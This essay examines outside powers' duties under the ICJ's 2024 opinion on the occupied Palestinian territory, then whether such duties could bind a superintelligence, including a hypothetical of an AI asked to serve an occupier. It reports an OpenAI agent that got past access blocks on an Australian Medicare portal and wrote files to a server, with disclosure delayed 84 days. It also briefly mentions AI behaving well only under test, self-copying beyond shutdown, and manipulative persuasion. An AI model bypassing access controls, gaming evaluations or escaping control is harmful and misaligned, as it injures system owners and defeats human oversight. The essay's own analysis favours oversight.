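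The opinion's influence is easier to find in trade with the settlements. Slovenia banned imports of settlement goods in August 2025, Spain did so by decree in September, and the Belgian and Dutch governments announced plans for similar bans. Slovenia and Spain acted at the height of public anger about Gaza, and Spain presented its decree as a measure against genocide there. But settlement goods come from the West Bank, East Jerusalem and the Golan Heights, not from Gaza. A government responding only to the war had no particular reason to target them, whereas the opinion and the Assembly's resolution both addressed this trade.

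Ireland offers a better test of the opinion's effect. In 2018 an independent senator introduced a bill to ban settlement goods, but successive governments held it back because they believed that EU law left trade policy to the Union. The government still held that position in the first months of the war. In October 2024 it said that the Court's opinion had changed the legal context and that it would look again at the bill, and in June 2025 it published its own draft. The order of events and the government's stated reason suggest that the opinion removed a legal obstacle. The war probably created the political will, and an approaching election may have helped. Nobody can say whether the opinion or the war alone would have led Ireland to act.

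The evidence on investment from Norway's pension fund is similar. Its ethics council told the finance ministry in August 2024 that it had widened its test for companies linked to the settlements, partly because of the opinion. Later that year, the fund sold its shares in Bezeq, an Israeli telecommunications company that serves settlements. Fifteen years earlier, without any comparable war, it had sold its shares in Elbit because of the company's work on the wall, so it plausibly would have done something like this in any case.

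States did much less after the 2004 Wall opinion than after the 2024 opinion. Either the war in Gaza or the stronger ruling could account for the difference, since both were new in 2024. No war on that scale accompanied the Wall opinion, which concerned one structure and gave no list of forbidden dealings. Governments' actions on settlement trade once Gaza is no longer in the news might make the cause clearer.

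### Recognition of Palestine

Britain, Canada, Australia and Portugal recognised the State of Palestine on 21 September 2025. France and several smaller European states followed over the next day, bringing the total, by the usual count, to 157 of the 193 UN members. These decisions had great symbolic importance, but the opinion had not required them. The Court wrote of the Palestinians' right to an independent state without saying whether they already had one. Gómez Robledo (2024) wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Gómez Robledo* that this wording cast doubt on a state that 149 governments already recognised.

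The movement towards recognition also began before the ruling. In April 2024, as Gómez Robledo recounts, twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members supported admitting Palestine to the United Nations, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly backed Palestine's membership the next month with 143 votes. Spain, Ireland and Norway recognised Palestine at the end of May. In July 2025 Britain said it would do the same unless Israel took steps that included a ceasefire in Gaza and a commitment not to annex the West Bank. Given those conditions, the war is more likely than the ruling to have been the immediate cause of Britain's announcement, though annexation was also a concern.

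The condition was also odd because Britain accepted the Palestinians' right to self-determination, yet offered not to recognise their state if Israel behaved better. Recognition can promote self-determination, but Britain used it to put pressure on the occupier, and the Palestinians could do nothing to meet the terms. Recognition also doesn't replace the duties in the opinion, since a government can open a Palestinian embassy and still import settlement goods.

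### The October 2025 opinion and resolution 2803

The Court issued another opinion on the territory on 22 October 2025. *Obligations of Israel to the UN in the Occupied Palestinian Territory* (International Court of Justice, 2025) addressed what Israel owed to the United Nations, other international organisations and third states working there. The Assembly had requested the opinion after Israel passed laws against UNRWA, the UN agency for Palestinian refugees. The judges found that Israel had to allow and assist UN relief for Gaza, including through UNRWA. They also held, by ten votes to one with Sebutinde dissenting, that Israel must fully respect the privileges and immunities of UN officials. They said little about outsiders' own duties, but the opinion protected one way for them to help a people without going through the occupier.

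Less than four weeks later, on 17 November 2025, the Security Council adopted resolution 2803 by thirteen votes to none, with China and Russia abstaining. The resolution endorsed President Trump's plan to end the war in Gaza, welcomed a Board of Peace as a transitional administration and authorised an international force. The board and the force are authorised until the end of 2027. Israeli troops are to withdraw in stages tied to the disarmament of Gaza, on terms to be agreed with the Israeli military. Under the resolution, conditions "may finally be in place" for a credible pathway to Palestinian self-determination and statehood once reconstruction has advanced and the Palestinian Authority has carried out reforms.

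The resolution does not mention the 2024 opinion. It came out of the war and American diplomacy, and would probably have looked much the same had the Court never ruled. It fits the opinion in that the Court had left the practical arrangements to the General Assembly and the Security Council. But it fits poorly in two ways. It covers Gaza but not the West Bank or East Jerusalem, where the evidence of annexation was strongest. It also treats self-determination as something that reforms may one day make possible, although the Court called the right inalienable and the General Assembly had said in 1960 that unpreparedness should never delay independence.

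The Court said only that an *occupying power* may not attach conditions to the right, and the Council is not an occupying power. A defender of the resolution could add that it describes when a path to statehood might open, and does not make the right itself depend on reform. That distinction is easier to accept if the transition ends in 2027 and the Palestinians then choose their own government. The Palestinian Authority welcomed the resolution and Hamas rejected it, but the people of Gaza had no vote on who would administer them. States that send troops or money are cooperating with the United Nations, as the Court said they must, but they still have to make sure they are not helping to prolong the situation the Court told Israel to end.

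## Whether duties written for states can bind a superintelligence

The duties the International Court of Justice listed in 2024 apply to states and international organisations. A superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, would be neither. Nobody is known to have built one, and no court has applied the duties of outside powers to an AI system, so any answer has to be argued from existing rulings. The duties might bind the state that uses the system or the system itself, or its makers might build them into its design.

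### Genies and sovereigns

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished an AI that acts as a genie from one that acts as a sovereign. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign has a standing mandate to act on its own towards broad aims, perhaps over a very long time. This use of "sovereign" is unrelated to the sovereignty of states.

A government that wants to fish in the waters of an occupied territory could tell a genie to draft an agreement with the occupier, and the genie would write the text and stop. A sovereign with a mandate to keep the region prosperous might decide for itself whether to make an agreement, whom to negotiate with and what the occupied people should get from it.

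A genie could comply with the duties to abstain. It could respect non-recognition by refusing to draft a treaty in which the occupier signs for the occupied people, and non-assistance by refusing to plan the occupier's supply routes. The duty to cooperate in ending a breach suits it less well because it acts only on command, so that duty stays with the government giving the commands. A sovereign could in principle carry out every duty on the Court's list, because it would choose its own projects. Of the two, only the sovereign could be an outside power in its own right, since a genie has no policy towards a people apart from its user's.

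The line between a genie and a sovereign depends partly on the command. A genie told to "settle the dispute over Western Sahara" would have almost as much discretion as a sovereign until it finished. Who owes what depends more on how many decisions people have handed to the system than on what they call it.

### The state that uses the system

A state can act only through others, such as ministers, soldiers and customs officers. The rules of attribution in the International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility determine whose conduct counts as the state's own, and three of these rules could cover an AI system.

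| Article | Whose conduct counts as the state's | Possible AI case |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Its organs, such as a ministry or an army | A law makes the system part of the foreign ministry |
| 5 | Bodies that its law empowers to exercise governmental authority | A company's system issues customs certificates under a statute |
| 8 | Private persons acting on its instructions or under its direction or control | Officials direct a company's system through an operation abroad |

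Under Article 7, a state is responsible for what its organs and the bodies it has empowered do in their official capacity, even when they exceed their authority or disobey instructions.

*Treaty-Following AI*, an article on how AI agents might help states keep their treaties, applies these rules to agents that governments deploy. An AI agent is a system that can pursue a goal through software without step-by-step instructions. The article argues that a state would often be responsible for such an agent even if no law had made it an organ. The agent would run on computing power the state supplied and act on goals the state set, so it could count as a *de facto* organ, a category the Court recognised in its 1986 judgment on Nicaragua.

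The main obstacle is the Commission's commentary, under which a state has acted only if there was "some action or omission" by people. Some lawyers conclude that existing law cannot treat an AI system as a state's agent. *Treaty-Following AI* replies that "some" requires little, and that deploying, configuring or prompting the system could be enough. This is convincing for a genie, because an official has to give the command, but less so for a sovereign that an official switched on ten years ago. Even then, leaving it running is arguably an omission.

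Control is a bigger problem, because under Article 8 a state that gave no specific instructions is responsible only if it had "effective control" of the operation. *Treaty-Following AI* acknowledges that this fits awkwardly with its warnings about agents that break the law without orders. It argues that a state can stop an AI agent directly by cutting off its computing power, whereas it can usually only threaten a militia with consequences. But if a superintelligence had copied itself to computers abroad, or ministers relied on it too heavily to turn it off, the state might no longer have effective control when the system was most dangerous. Articles 4 and 7 avoid this problem because they make a state responsible for its organs even when those organs disobey instructions. The paper's suggestion that treaties should expressly make states responsible for the systems they deploy would avoid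 it too.

State responsibility does not usually depend on intent, but Article 16, on helping another state commit a wrongful act, requires knowledge of the circumstances. Suppose a trade ministry lets a genie approve export licences. The genie works out from shipping records, which no official reads, that a buyer will use bulldozers to build settlements on occupied land, and it approves the sale anyway. If only officials' knowledge counts, a government could escape responsibility by delegating more decisions and reading fewer reports. It would be better to count what the genie worked out as the ministry's knowledge, but no court has said so. The problem affects the duty of non-assistance in Article 41 less, because that article does not mention knowledge.

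### Private developers and the Medicare breach

Companies build the most capable AI systems today, and a state is not normally responsible for what private companies do. But it does owe due diligence, which means taking reasonable care to stop people under its jurisdiction from violating other states' rights. A state breaches this duty by failing to take care, not merely because harm occurs.

The Commission's work on cross-border harm defines such harm by its "physical consequences", which seems to exclude copying files from a foreign server. But *Treaty-Following AI* quotes the international lawyer Talita Dias, who reports that most states that have taken a position think due diligence applies online too.

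A people without a state needs more than this, because the general duty protects the rights of states. The 2024 opinion may help, because in it the court told governments to take steps to prevent private trade and investment that sustain Israel's unlawful presence in Palestinian territory. If a government must watch its importers and banks, it presumably must also watch an AI company whose system plans roads and water supplies for settlements. The standard of reasonable care for governments should also rise as AI systems become more capable, because a careless release could do more damage.

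An incident in Australia in June 2026, though it did not involve self-determination, shows who has to answer when a company's agent goes wrong. OpenAI was testing an agent by having it research public spending on medicine. According to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, on 18 June the agent got around blocks on a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and opened non-public files. OpenAI said the information included aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that it had found no evidence of access to patient records.

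According to TechRadar's *OpenAI agent allegedly hacks Australian government healthcare website*, the agent also wrote files to an internal server. OpenAI discovered the breach on 11 August. On 10 September, 84 days after the breach occurred, it told the Australian agency that runs the portal by emailing a public mailbox that researchers usually use to report security flaws. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact relatively minor.

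Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Albanese's government set up a taskforce to consider, among other things, whether anyone had committed a crime and whether the law was adequate, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’ to reveal agents*.

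In Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack*, the lawyer Blaine Hattie explains that an AI agent has no legal personality and so cannot hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove that the person or company that deployed the agent had the necessary intent or knowledge. Hattie thinks this would be very difficult if the agent did something they neither directed nor foresaw. Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, thinks Australia should prosecute OpenAI anyway.

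Australia would have little basis for attributing the breach to the United States, because OpenAI is a private company and was running its own test. It could argue that American authorities had failed to use due diligence, but it would have to show what reasonable care required of them. If an American government agency had run the same agent on official business, Article 7 could have made the United States responsible even though the agent exceeded its instructions. Australia would not have had to prove that anyone intended the breach. A people harmed by a private company's superintelligence would therefore have a weaker claim against a state than a people harmed by a government's.

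### A bearer of duties in its own right

This gap could be closed by placing the duties on the system itself. International law has gradually given rights or duties to many actors besides states. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions international organisations, individuals, armed groups, the Holy See and non-self-governing peoples. In 2024 the Court extended the duty of non-recognition to international organisations, which can give effect to an annexation through their own decisions. A sovereign superintelligence could also give effect to an annexation by choosing whose land titles to accept in millions of transactions.

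The Court also said in 2024, following its Namibia opinion, that a state's responsibility for acts affecting other states depends on its effective control of territory, whatever the territory's legal status. The point was to prevent an occupier from avoiding responsibility by saying it has no lawful title to the land, not to establish a general principle that whoever holds power must answer for how they use it. The statement is about states, and about control of territory rather than control of an operation, which is the test under Article 8. It also concerns whoever rules the territory. If a superintelligence governed a people's land, it would no longer be an outside power, and its first obligation would be to stop governing it.

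The comparison with international organisations has a similar weakness. States create these organisations by treaty, define their powers and send people to run them. A superintelligence would have none of this unless states provided it. Companies are a closer comparison. Some are richer than many states, yet *Treaty-Following AI* notes that they are generally considered to lack international legal personality, so power alone does not seem to confer it.

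States might seem to be an exception because, on one common view, they exist as a matter of fact and other governments only acknowledge that fact. Gómez Robledo took that view of Palestine in 2024, citing the four criteria in the Montevideo Convention of 1933: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to conduct foreign relations. A superintelligence might conduct foreign relations very well, but it would have no population or territory of its own.

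Governments could still agree to give AI systems international duties. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that this is unlikely, and that it would be unwise because separate legal personality would blur the deploying state's responsibility. A minister accused of helping an occupier could blame the AI system. The system couldn't pay reparations unless someone had given it money, and no one could sue it in the International Court of Justice, where only states can be parties. This objection is strong if the system's duties replace the state's, but the state could keep its own duties, just as a government remains responsible when a court convicts one of its soldiers of a war crime.

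### Duties built into the design

Engineers could also try to make a system act as the law requires without settling whether the system itself owes anything. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI agents that serve their users loyally but "refuse to take actions that violate applicable legal duties". The agents would have a strong general motivation to obey the law, rather than a list of commands written into their code. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that governments should verify that agents will obey the law before giving them public power, and that agents should obey it even when someone orders them to break it.

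The law-following AI proposal treats an AI agent as a legal actor that has duties but not the full rights of a legal person. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025), a critical evaluation, calls this the proposal's central innovation. It might allow domestic law to place duties on agents without taking the larger step of making them legal persons.

An AI agent designed to obey the law could protect a people under occupation sooner than a court could. The International Court of Justice ruled on the Chagos Islands more than fifty years after Britain detached them, whereas a well-designed agent would refuse to draft such an order. But the agent would have to decide which law applies, and in an annexed territory that is often in dispute. An agent registering land sales in East Timor in 1990 would have found Indonesian law in force. An agent working for the Australian government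 would have found an Australian statute applying the Timor Gap treaty. Both could have followed those laws perfectly while doing what the duty of non-recognition is supposed to prevent.

The designers would therefore have to rank outside powers' duties above conflicting domestic law. *Law-Following AI 1*, an early online essay, leaves room for this because it defines law-following as compliance with "some defined set of human-originating rules", not with every law. But somebody would have to include these duties in the set, and a government that trades with an occupier may not want to.

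A system might also evade a law by persuading people to change it. Peremptory norms provide some protection, because states cannot agree to depart from them. A very persuasive system could still talk governments into calling an unlawful outcome lawful.

*Treaty-Following AI* adapts the proposal to relations between states. Its agents would follow their government's instructions unless doing so would breach a designated treaty. They would treat the treaty as a technical limit on their actions, not as a source of duties they owe. This is meant to stop governments from using AI "henchmen", which are loyal to their government but indifferent to the law. Human officials sometimes refuse unlawful orders, leak them to the press or worry about foreign sanctions. An AI henchman would be less likely to do any of these, and other governments would struggle to tell whether anyone had ordered its breaches.

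An AI built to follow a treaty would protect peoples only if the treaty protected them. *Treaty-Following AI* concentrates on new treaties about AI and leaves the rest of international law, including custom, for later work. The duties of outsiders rest largely on custom, so governments would have to write them into the treaty. The Namibia opinion's list of forbidden dealings would be a good model because it is specific enough for a machine to follow.

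A more serious objection is that states make treaties, and a people without a state usually has no part in negotiating them. An agent designed to follow the Timor Gap treaty would have divided the oil as Australia and Indonesia had agreed. *Treaty-Following AI* argues that treaties have more legitimacy than a private company's code because public authorities consented to them, though it accepts that outsiders may find some treaties unjust. This defence fails for a people whose occupier signed in its place. A treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is void, so an agent that obeyed international law would first have to judge whether its own treaty was valid. But the more freely an agent can make that judgment, the less other governments can rely on it to keep the treaty.

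It is also uncertain whether anyone can make such agents reliable. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that AI-written submissions to the 2025 Jessup competition, a mock trial in international law, received average to superior scores. But the legal scholars Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found that the models they tested did not follow the method for identifying customary law, even though they could describe it correctly. The models searched the literature generally and drew on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations, instead of examining what states do and what states believe the law requires. An agent that made this mistake could easily misjudge what custom requires of outsiders.

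Newer models may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but greater ability makes other problems worse. An agent may prefer interpretations that suit its user, or behave well only when it detects a test. *Treaty-Following AI* warns that a skilled enough legal reasoner could defend a breach so well that human reviewers could not find the flaw in its argument. Reviewers of a superintelligence should assume from the start that they could not find such flaws.

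### The developers' own rules

Some developers already publish rules for their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes the character and conduct Anthropic wants from its model, Claude, and calls powerful AI models "a new kind of force in the world". A passage quoted in the law review essay *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* says that Claude should refuse to help "concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even if Anthropic asks, and compares this to a soldier refusing to fire on peaceful protesters. Like the duty of non-assistance, this rule requires the model to withhold help from wrongdoing but not to prevent it.

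OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. The goals of the October 2025 edition are to make models useful, prevent serious harm and protect the company's licence to operate (OpenAI, 2025). *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, by the blogger thezvi, lists "Comply with applicable laws" among the top-level rules of an earlier edition. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". The models are meant to follow a chain of command that includes the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. In Bostrom's terms, OpenAI wants its models to be genies that can refuse some commands, rather than sovereigns.

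Neither Anthropic's passage on illegitimate power nor OpenAI's rule on applicable laws mentions peoples or self-determination. Anthropic's wording could plausibly cover a request to help plan an annexation. It is less likely to stop a model from preparing customs papers for goods from an annexed territory or surveying its seabed, because routine work does not look like a seizure of power. Yet the economic dealings that the Namibia opinion ruled out often consist of such work. OpenAI's rule has the same difficulty as law-following AI, since the applicable law may be the occupier's. Both documents are company policies that the company can rewrite, and they give a people no legal claim if a model does not follow them.

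## How a superintelligence would respect a people's choice and withhold help from a violator

The rulings on the duties of outside powers concern states, so applying those duties to a superintelligence is an argument from the rulings, not settled law. In an invented case that helps test the argument, a foreign power seized a territory of two million people twenty years ago, and the International Court of Justice has since advised that its presence there is unlawful. The foreign power now asks a superintelligence to run the territory's land registry, sell its copper and forecast unrest. The people's elected council, which meets in exile, objects to all three requests.

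The registry lists 300,000 plots of land. The foreign power took 20,000 of them from families who fled, and wants to give that land to settlers from its own country. The copper sells for $2 billion a year, slightly more than the garrison costs. If the system can refuse requests, whether because of the law or because of its design, it still has to work out which ones to refuse.

### Leaving the decisions to the people

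A system that respects a people's right to decide its own political status can't govern that people. Running the land registry could easily amount to governing. Whoever settles disputed titles decides which families can live where, and if foreign officials sign whatever the system produces, the system is making those decisions. If the system turned the foreign power away and ran the registry on its own authority, the people would still have no say in who governs them.

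The system might offer to hold the registry only until local clerks were ready. Part of this offer is legitimate. In its Chagos opinion, the International Court of Justice read the Charter's rules on colonies as resting on the progressive development of their institutions, so an outsider may train clerks or help draft a land code if the council asks. But the outsider can't keep the power until it is satisfied with the results, because in 1960 the General Assembly rejected unreadiness as an excuse for delaying independence. South Africa made a related argument about Namibia when its representative said that tribal and cultural divisions might restrict self-determination there to "some kind of autonomy and local self-government". Muhammad Zafrulla Khan, the Court's president, replied in a declaration attached to the Court's 1971 Namibia opinion that this in effect denied self-determination.

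A superintelligence would be an unusually bad judge of readiness. If it measured the clerks against its own performance, they would never pass, and neither would the civil servants of any rich democracy. *The Fundamental Wrong of Colonialism* (Agrawal and Buchanan 2025) argues that colonialism's basic wrong was regarding colonised peoples as incapable of managing their own affairs, like children. Colonial officials were mistaken about that. A superintelligence might be right that it could manage a people's affairs better, but that wouldn't mean the people can't manage them. Most adults keep control of their own money even though an accountant would handle it better.

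The foreign power could also try to show that the people had agreed. Suppose it holds a ballot on letting the system run the registry, and 60 per cent vote yes, but the system already supplies the territory's clinics and pays its pensions. Under the Chagos opinion, consent that a people gives under a ruler's authority needs heightened scrutiny, and dependence on a supplier is a similar reason for doubt. The political theorist Lea Ypi, in *What's Wrong with Colonialism*, describes peoples who made agreements with Europeans after coming to depend on goods that Europeans had introduced, such as alcohol and guns. She also discusses the Treaty of Waitangi of 1840. In the English text, Maori chiefs ceded "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" to Queen Victoria. In the Maori text, they gave up government over their land but kept the unqualified exercise of their chieftainship, which was close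 to what they ceded in the English text.

Persuasion is a further problem because it can work without threats, dependence or lies. A system that knew each voter's worries could give each one the argument most likely to move them, in a million private conversations that no opponent would hear. Ypi treats consent as an imperfect guide to what people want, partly because they can consent to a manipulative offer. A yes vote would be more credible if the clinics and pensions continued whatever the result, voters could reverse their decision later, and somebody other than the system wrote the question. The Chagos opinion notes that the General Assembly monitors even the wording of questions put to a colony's people.

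The system should also stay out of the campaign. It could answer factual questions in public, where others could dispute the answers, but its choice of which facts to mention first would still influence voters. When the ballot concerns the system's own powers, voters would do better to get their information elsewhere.

### Records, contracts and official acts

Non-recognition requires the system not to treat the foreign power's rule as lawful, with the Namibia opinion's exception for acts that others can ignore "only to the detriment of the inhabitants". Applied to the invented case, the rule and its exception might work like this:

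| Act of the foreign power | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Birth, death or marriage certificate | Valid | The Court named these, and ignoring them would harm only the inhabitants |
| Medical record, or a doctor's licence when a patient needs care | Valid | The patient would suffer, and nobody's claim to the land depends on it |
| Registration of a house sale between two residents | Valid for now, subject to review by the people's own courts | Families need to prove that they own their homes |
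| Grant of a seized plot to a settler | Invalid | It would complete the seizure |
| Mining licence or contract to sell copper | Invalid | The foreign power has no right to sell the people's minerals |
| Treaty with a neighbour over the territory's waters | Invalid | The foreign power cannot act for the people |

Under the Court's test, an official act keeps its effect if ignoring it would only harm the territory's inhabitants. Those inhabitants include a settler family that paid for a seized plot and would lose its home if the system ignored the grant. But ignoring the grant also protects the family that fled, so harm to inhabitants is not the only effect. The Court was also concerned with the people of Namibia, not with everyone who had moved there under South African rule.

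The house sale is harder, because if the system rejects the sale document, a widow may be unable to show that her home is hers. But if it accepts the document because the foreign power's registrar stamped it, it treats the registrar as a lawful authority. The system could instead accept the document as evidence of what the buyer and seller agreed, and give no weight to the stamp.

Anyone who withholds recognition can still acknowledge facts. The system could record the settler as the occupant of a seized plot and the family that fled as its owner, so that a fire brigade could learn who lives there and a bank considering a mortgage could learn who owns it. In the Wall case, Judge Kooijmans could not see what it meant to refuse recognition to a physical fact. This approach partly answers him, because the system would accept the fact and refuse the legal status that the foreign power attaches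 to it.

Human judges already have to make such distinctions. Lawyers call the Court's allowance for ordinary acts the "Namibia exception". *Les juges nationaux et la CourEDH comme juges internes* (Daloia, 2024) studies how national judges and the European Court of Human Rights apply it, and describes their approach in its title as between indifference and reverence. Uneven decisions are unfair to the people who get the bad ones, but they limit the damage any one judge can do. A superintelligence that misclassified a type of document could make the same mistake for two million people on the same day. Residents would therefore need a way to appeal to humans, preferably chosen by the council, and the system would have to keep the original records so that an appeal could undo the error.

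### Which requests maintain the situation

In 1971 the International Court of Justice ruled out dealings over Namibia that "may entrench" South Africa's hold on it. Because of the word "may", no one has to prove that a particular contract kept South Africa in power. In 2024 the court cited a General Assembly resolution that asked states not to give Israel assistance "to be used specifically in connection with settlements". These texts suggest asking whether the help concerns the territory and whether it could strengthen the foreign power's hold there.

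The copper sale fails on both counts. The 2024 opinion describes a people's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources as customary law and part of self-determination. The Court also quoted a 1977 General Assembly resolution that called on states, international organisations, investment corporations and "all other institutions" not to help Israel exploit the resources of occupied land. The resolution was a recommendation and was not written with AI in mind, but its wording is broad enough to include a system that negotiates mineral contracts. In the invented case the copper pays for the garrison, so the better the system is at selling it, the more it helps the foreign power stay. A share for the people might satisfy the EU court's benefit test, but that court was not considering a presence that the International Court of Justice had found unlawful.

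The forecast of unrest is a harder case because it could be used to send ambulances or soldiers to a street. The foreign power wants it so that its troops can arrive before the protesters. Providing it would help suppress the people's objection to foreign rule, so the system should refuse. Publishing the forecast would still favor the foreign power, since only it has an army. But if the system learns that someone plans to bomb a market, it should warn the people in danger, for much the same reason that the Court protected Namibians' birth certificates. The foreign power will describe every protest as a threat to life, so the system would have to judge for itself which warnings to give.

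Running the registry involves both kinds of work. The system could keep birth certificates and old land titles safe while refusing to transfer the 20,000 seized plots. If the foreign power insisted that it do all of the work or none, the system could decline the contract and offer copies of the records to the council or a United Nations body. Even the partial service would help the foreign power, because good records make a foreign administration easier to put up with and cheaper to run. Still, it would be cruel to withhold that help from families who need to prove who their children are.

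A violator might get round a refusal by splitting a forbidden job into parts. One company asks for a geological model, another for a railway timetable and a third for a translation of a sales contract, and none of them mentions the territory. A human planner who saw only the timetable could honestly say he didn't know its purpose. A superintelligence that handled all three requests might have enough information to work out the purpose, and failing to connect them would be a poor excuse. But if it had to investigate every customer, it would end up watching everybody, which could threaten people's freedom more than the copper trade does. A reasonable compromise would be to use the information it already has and ask questions when a request contains an obvious clue, such as a map reference inside the territory.

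Most of what the system does for the foreign power would have nothing to do with the territory. The Namibia opinion did not require states to break off relations with South Africa itself, so the system could keep translating novels for the foreign power's citizens and balancing the electricity grid in its cities. A rough test is whether the customer would need the same service if the occupation ended. By this test, the system could translate hospital leaflets but not interrogations at the garrison.

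Electricity inside the territory is harder to classify if the same lines feed a hospital and a barracks. Cutting the power would kill patients, so the system should keep it on. If the barracks has its own line, the system can decline to manage that one.

A weakness of this test is that if the system saves the foreign power $2 billion a year in its own hospitals, the savings can pay for the garrison just as the copper did. The Court has not treated ordinary trade as forbidden assistance on that ground, and doing so would stop nearly all trade with an occupier. Under the law, though, a state whose help was indispensable to a wrongful act can share responsibility for all of the resulting injury, while one whose help was incidental answers for less. If the foreign power could not afford to hold the territory without the system, the help would be hard to call incidental, however ordinary each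 service looked.

### A sole provider, or a servant of both sides

If one of the world's nearly 200 states stops trading with an occupier, the occupier can usually buy from another, but a superintelligence might have no competitor. If it ran the foreign power's hospitals, ports and banks, withdrawing from all of them would shut down the country and harm even citizens who had voted against the occupation. That would be a heavier sanction than governments normally impose, and the Court has consistently left such measures to the political organs of the United Nations. A sole provider should therefore refuse work that entrenches the occupation but keep its general services running unless a competent body decides otherwise.

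Its monopoly would also be a problem before it refused anything. The International Court of Justice found in 2024 that Palestinians' dependence on Israel for basic goods and services impaired their right to self-determination. The court was describing an occupier that had helped create that dependence, and did not say that every large supplier violates the right. But a people that must avoid offending its only supplier has less control over its own affairs, whoever the supplier is. In the invented case, respecting the people's right would include making the system easier to replace. The system could, for instance, keep the registry in a format that clerks can read without it and help another supplier take over the clinics.

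Outside states are also separate from the parties, but the system may not be. The exiled council might use it to prepare for negotiations while the foreign power used it to plan the army's budget. A law firm would normally refuse to represent both sides of such a dispute, because it would know each client's secrets. The system would also have both sides' secrets, and if both followed its advice, the resulting peace agreement would be largely its work. Giving each side a separate copy with no shared memory would protect the secrets but do less to make the advice independent. Identical copies would probably reason in the same way and make the same mistakes, so the council would be safer using a different system.

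Advising the foreign power can also become something worse than helping it. Under international law, a state that directs and controls another state's wrongful act is responsible for the act itself. Advice does not count as direction, even when it is influential. But if the foreign power's ministers began approving the system's plans without reading them, the system would come close to running the occupation, and it would no longer have only the duties of an outsider.

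### The case for a wiser ruler

Now suppose the system offers to govern the territory itself for ten years. The foreign army would leave, and the system would take none of the copper money and hold a vote on independence at the end. If the territory has 50,000 births a year and 4 per cent of those children die before the age of five, halving that rate would save about 1,000 lives a year. Many residents would prefer the system's rule to the occupation, and some would prefer it to the exiled council.

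*Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) collects several philosophical arguments for accepting rule by a superintelligence, then rejects such rule. On Joseph Raz's account, an authority is legitimate if following its directions helps people do what they already have reason to do. A parent who wants her child to live has good reason to follow a ruler that knows how to prevent a disease that could kill the child. Other philosophers compare a government to a trustee, who must act in the beneficiaries' interests even if they did not choose the trustee. Robert Dahl, a leading critic of government by experts, argued that no group of people had shown the knowledge and virtue that governing required. A superintelligence might be the first candidate to meet the knowledge requirement.

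The rulings offer a partial answer. In 1971 the Court refused to weigh South Africa's good intentions, but the laws at issue discriminated by race, so the refusal does not prove that good results are always irrelevant. Khan's declaration is more relevant. He wrote that the administration had not only to believe in good faith that its policy served the inhabitants, but also to satisfy the supervising authority that it did. That standard works only if the supervisor can tell a good policy from a bad one, and a superintelligence's policies might be too hard for any human supervisor to judge.

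Ypi replies that colonialism is wrong because it creates a political association that denies some of its members equal and reciprocal terms. The terms can be unequal in how the parties make the rules as well as in what the rules contain, so a colonial power that governs competently and kindly, with good laws, still does wrong if it imposes them. She compares this to parents who push their daughter into marriage with a drunkard, regret it, and then force her to marry a richer and more considerate man. The daughter had no say in either marriage. The system's offer would put the people of the territory in much the same position.

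Ypi's account also needs no theory of who owns the land, which makes it easier to apply to a ruler with no country of its own. It is less clear that the account applies to a ruler that isn't a political community, since she defines colonialism as one people subjugating another, but her objection to imposed rules does not seem to depend on that part of the definition. Agrawal and Buchanan think she misidentified the fundamental wrong of colonialism. *What Is (Fundamentally or Per Se) Wrong with Colonialism* (2026) defends her by arguing that she was asking what is wrong with colonialism as such, which is a separate question from what is fundamentally wrong with it.

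However, Ypi shows only that benign rule is a wrong. She deliberately leaves open whether good results could sometimes outweigh it, and 1,000 children a year is a lot to weigh against a procedural wrong. A better answer is that the system can supply the medicine without governing. It could provide most of the benefits of its superior knowledge through advice and services that the council is free to accept or refuse. The hard case is a council that refuses a vaccine that works. Ypi accepts that a people may act wrongly in refusing a fair offer of political association, but she does not let the outsider impose it. Defenders of self-determination should admit that the same rule, applied to the vaccine, would let some children die whom the system could have saved.

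The philosopher Philip Pettit, as Rost explains, defines freedom differently, as non-domination. This means that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your life, whether or not they use it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. *Digital Domination* (2025) applies this tradition to AI. Under the system's ten-year government, residents would be free in Pettit's sense only if they could effectively challenge and control it. Rost doubts that they could, because challenging a decision requires understanding it well enough to see that it is arbitrary. Legislatures can delegate to a central bank because they can judge its work and take the power back, but a superintelligence would understand its supervisors far better than they understood it.

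Rost tests a superintelligence with limited governing powers in six ways and finds structural failures in four. Better institutions might fix two, keeping its powers narrow and coping with breakdowns. Rost thinks the other two, domination and the lack of reasons that citizens can follow, need new political theory. This may be too pessimistic about results that anyone can count, such as child deaths. Parents in the territory could see whether fewer children were dying, even if they couldn't follow the reasoning behind the health policy. They would find it much harder to know whether another policy would have done better, or whether the vote would be free after a decade of the system's influence.

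Pettit's standard may also cover more than its supporters want. Under it, a superintelligence that no one could control would dominate the people of the territory even if it refused every request and never governed anyone, because it could interfere whenever it liked. International law is less demanding, and does not hold a powerful state responsible for what happens in a weaker one merely because it could have intervened. The law can therefore forbid a superintelligence to govern, but it does little to address the danger of one that is merely able to interfere.

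The people could still hire the system. Self-determination already allows a people to enter a free association with another state and change the arrangement later. After the foreign army had left, a council that could dismiss the system might hire it to run the registry for two years and renew the contract if residents were satisfied. Before signing, the council would need enough trained clerks to run the registry without the system.

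## Whether a superintelligence should act to end a violation

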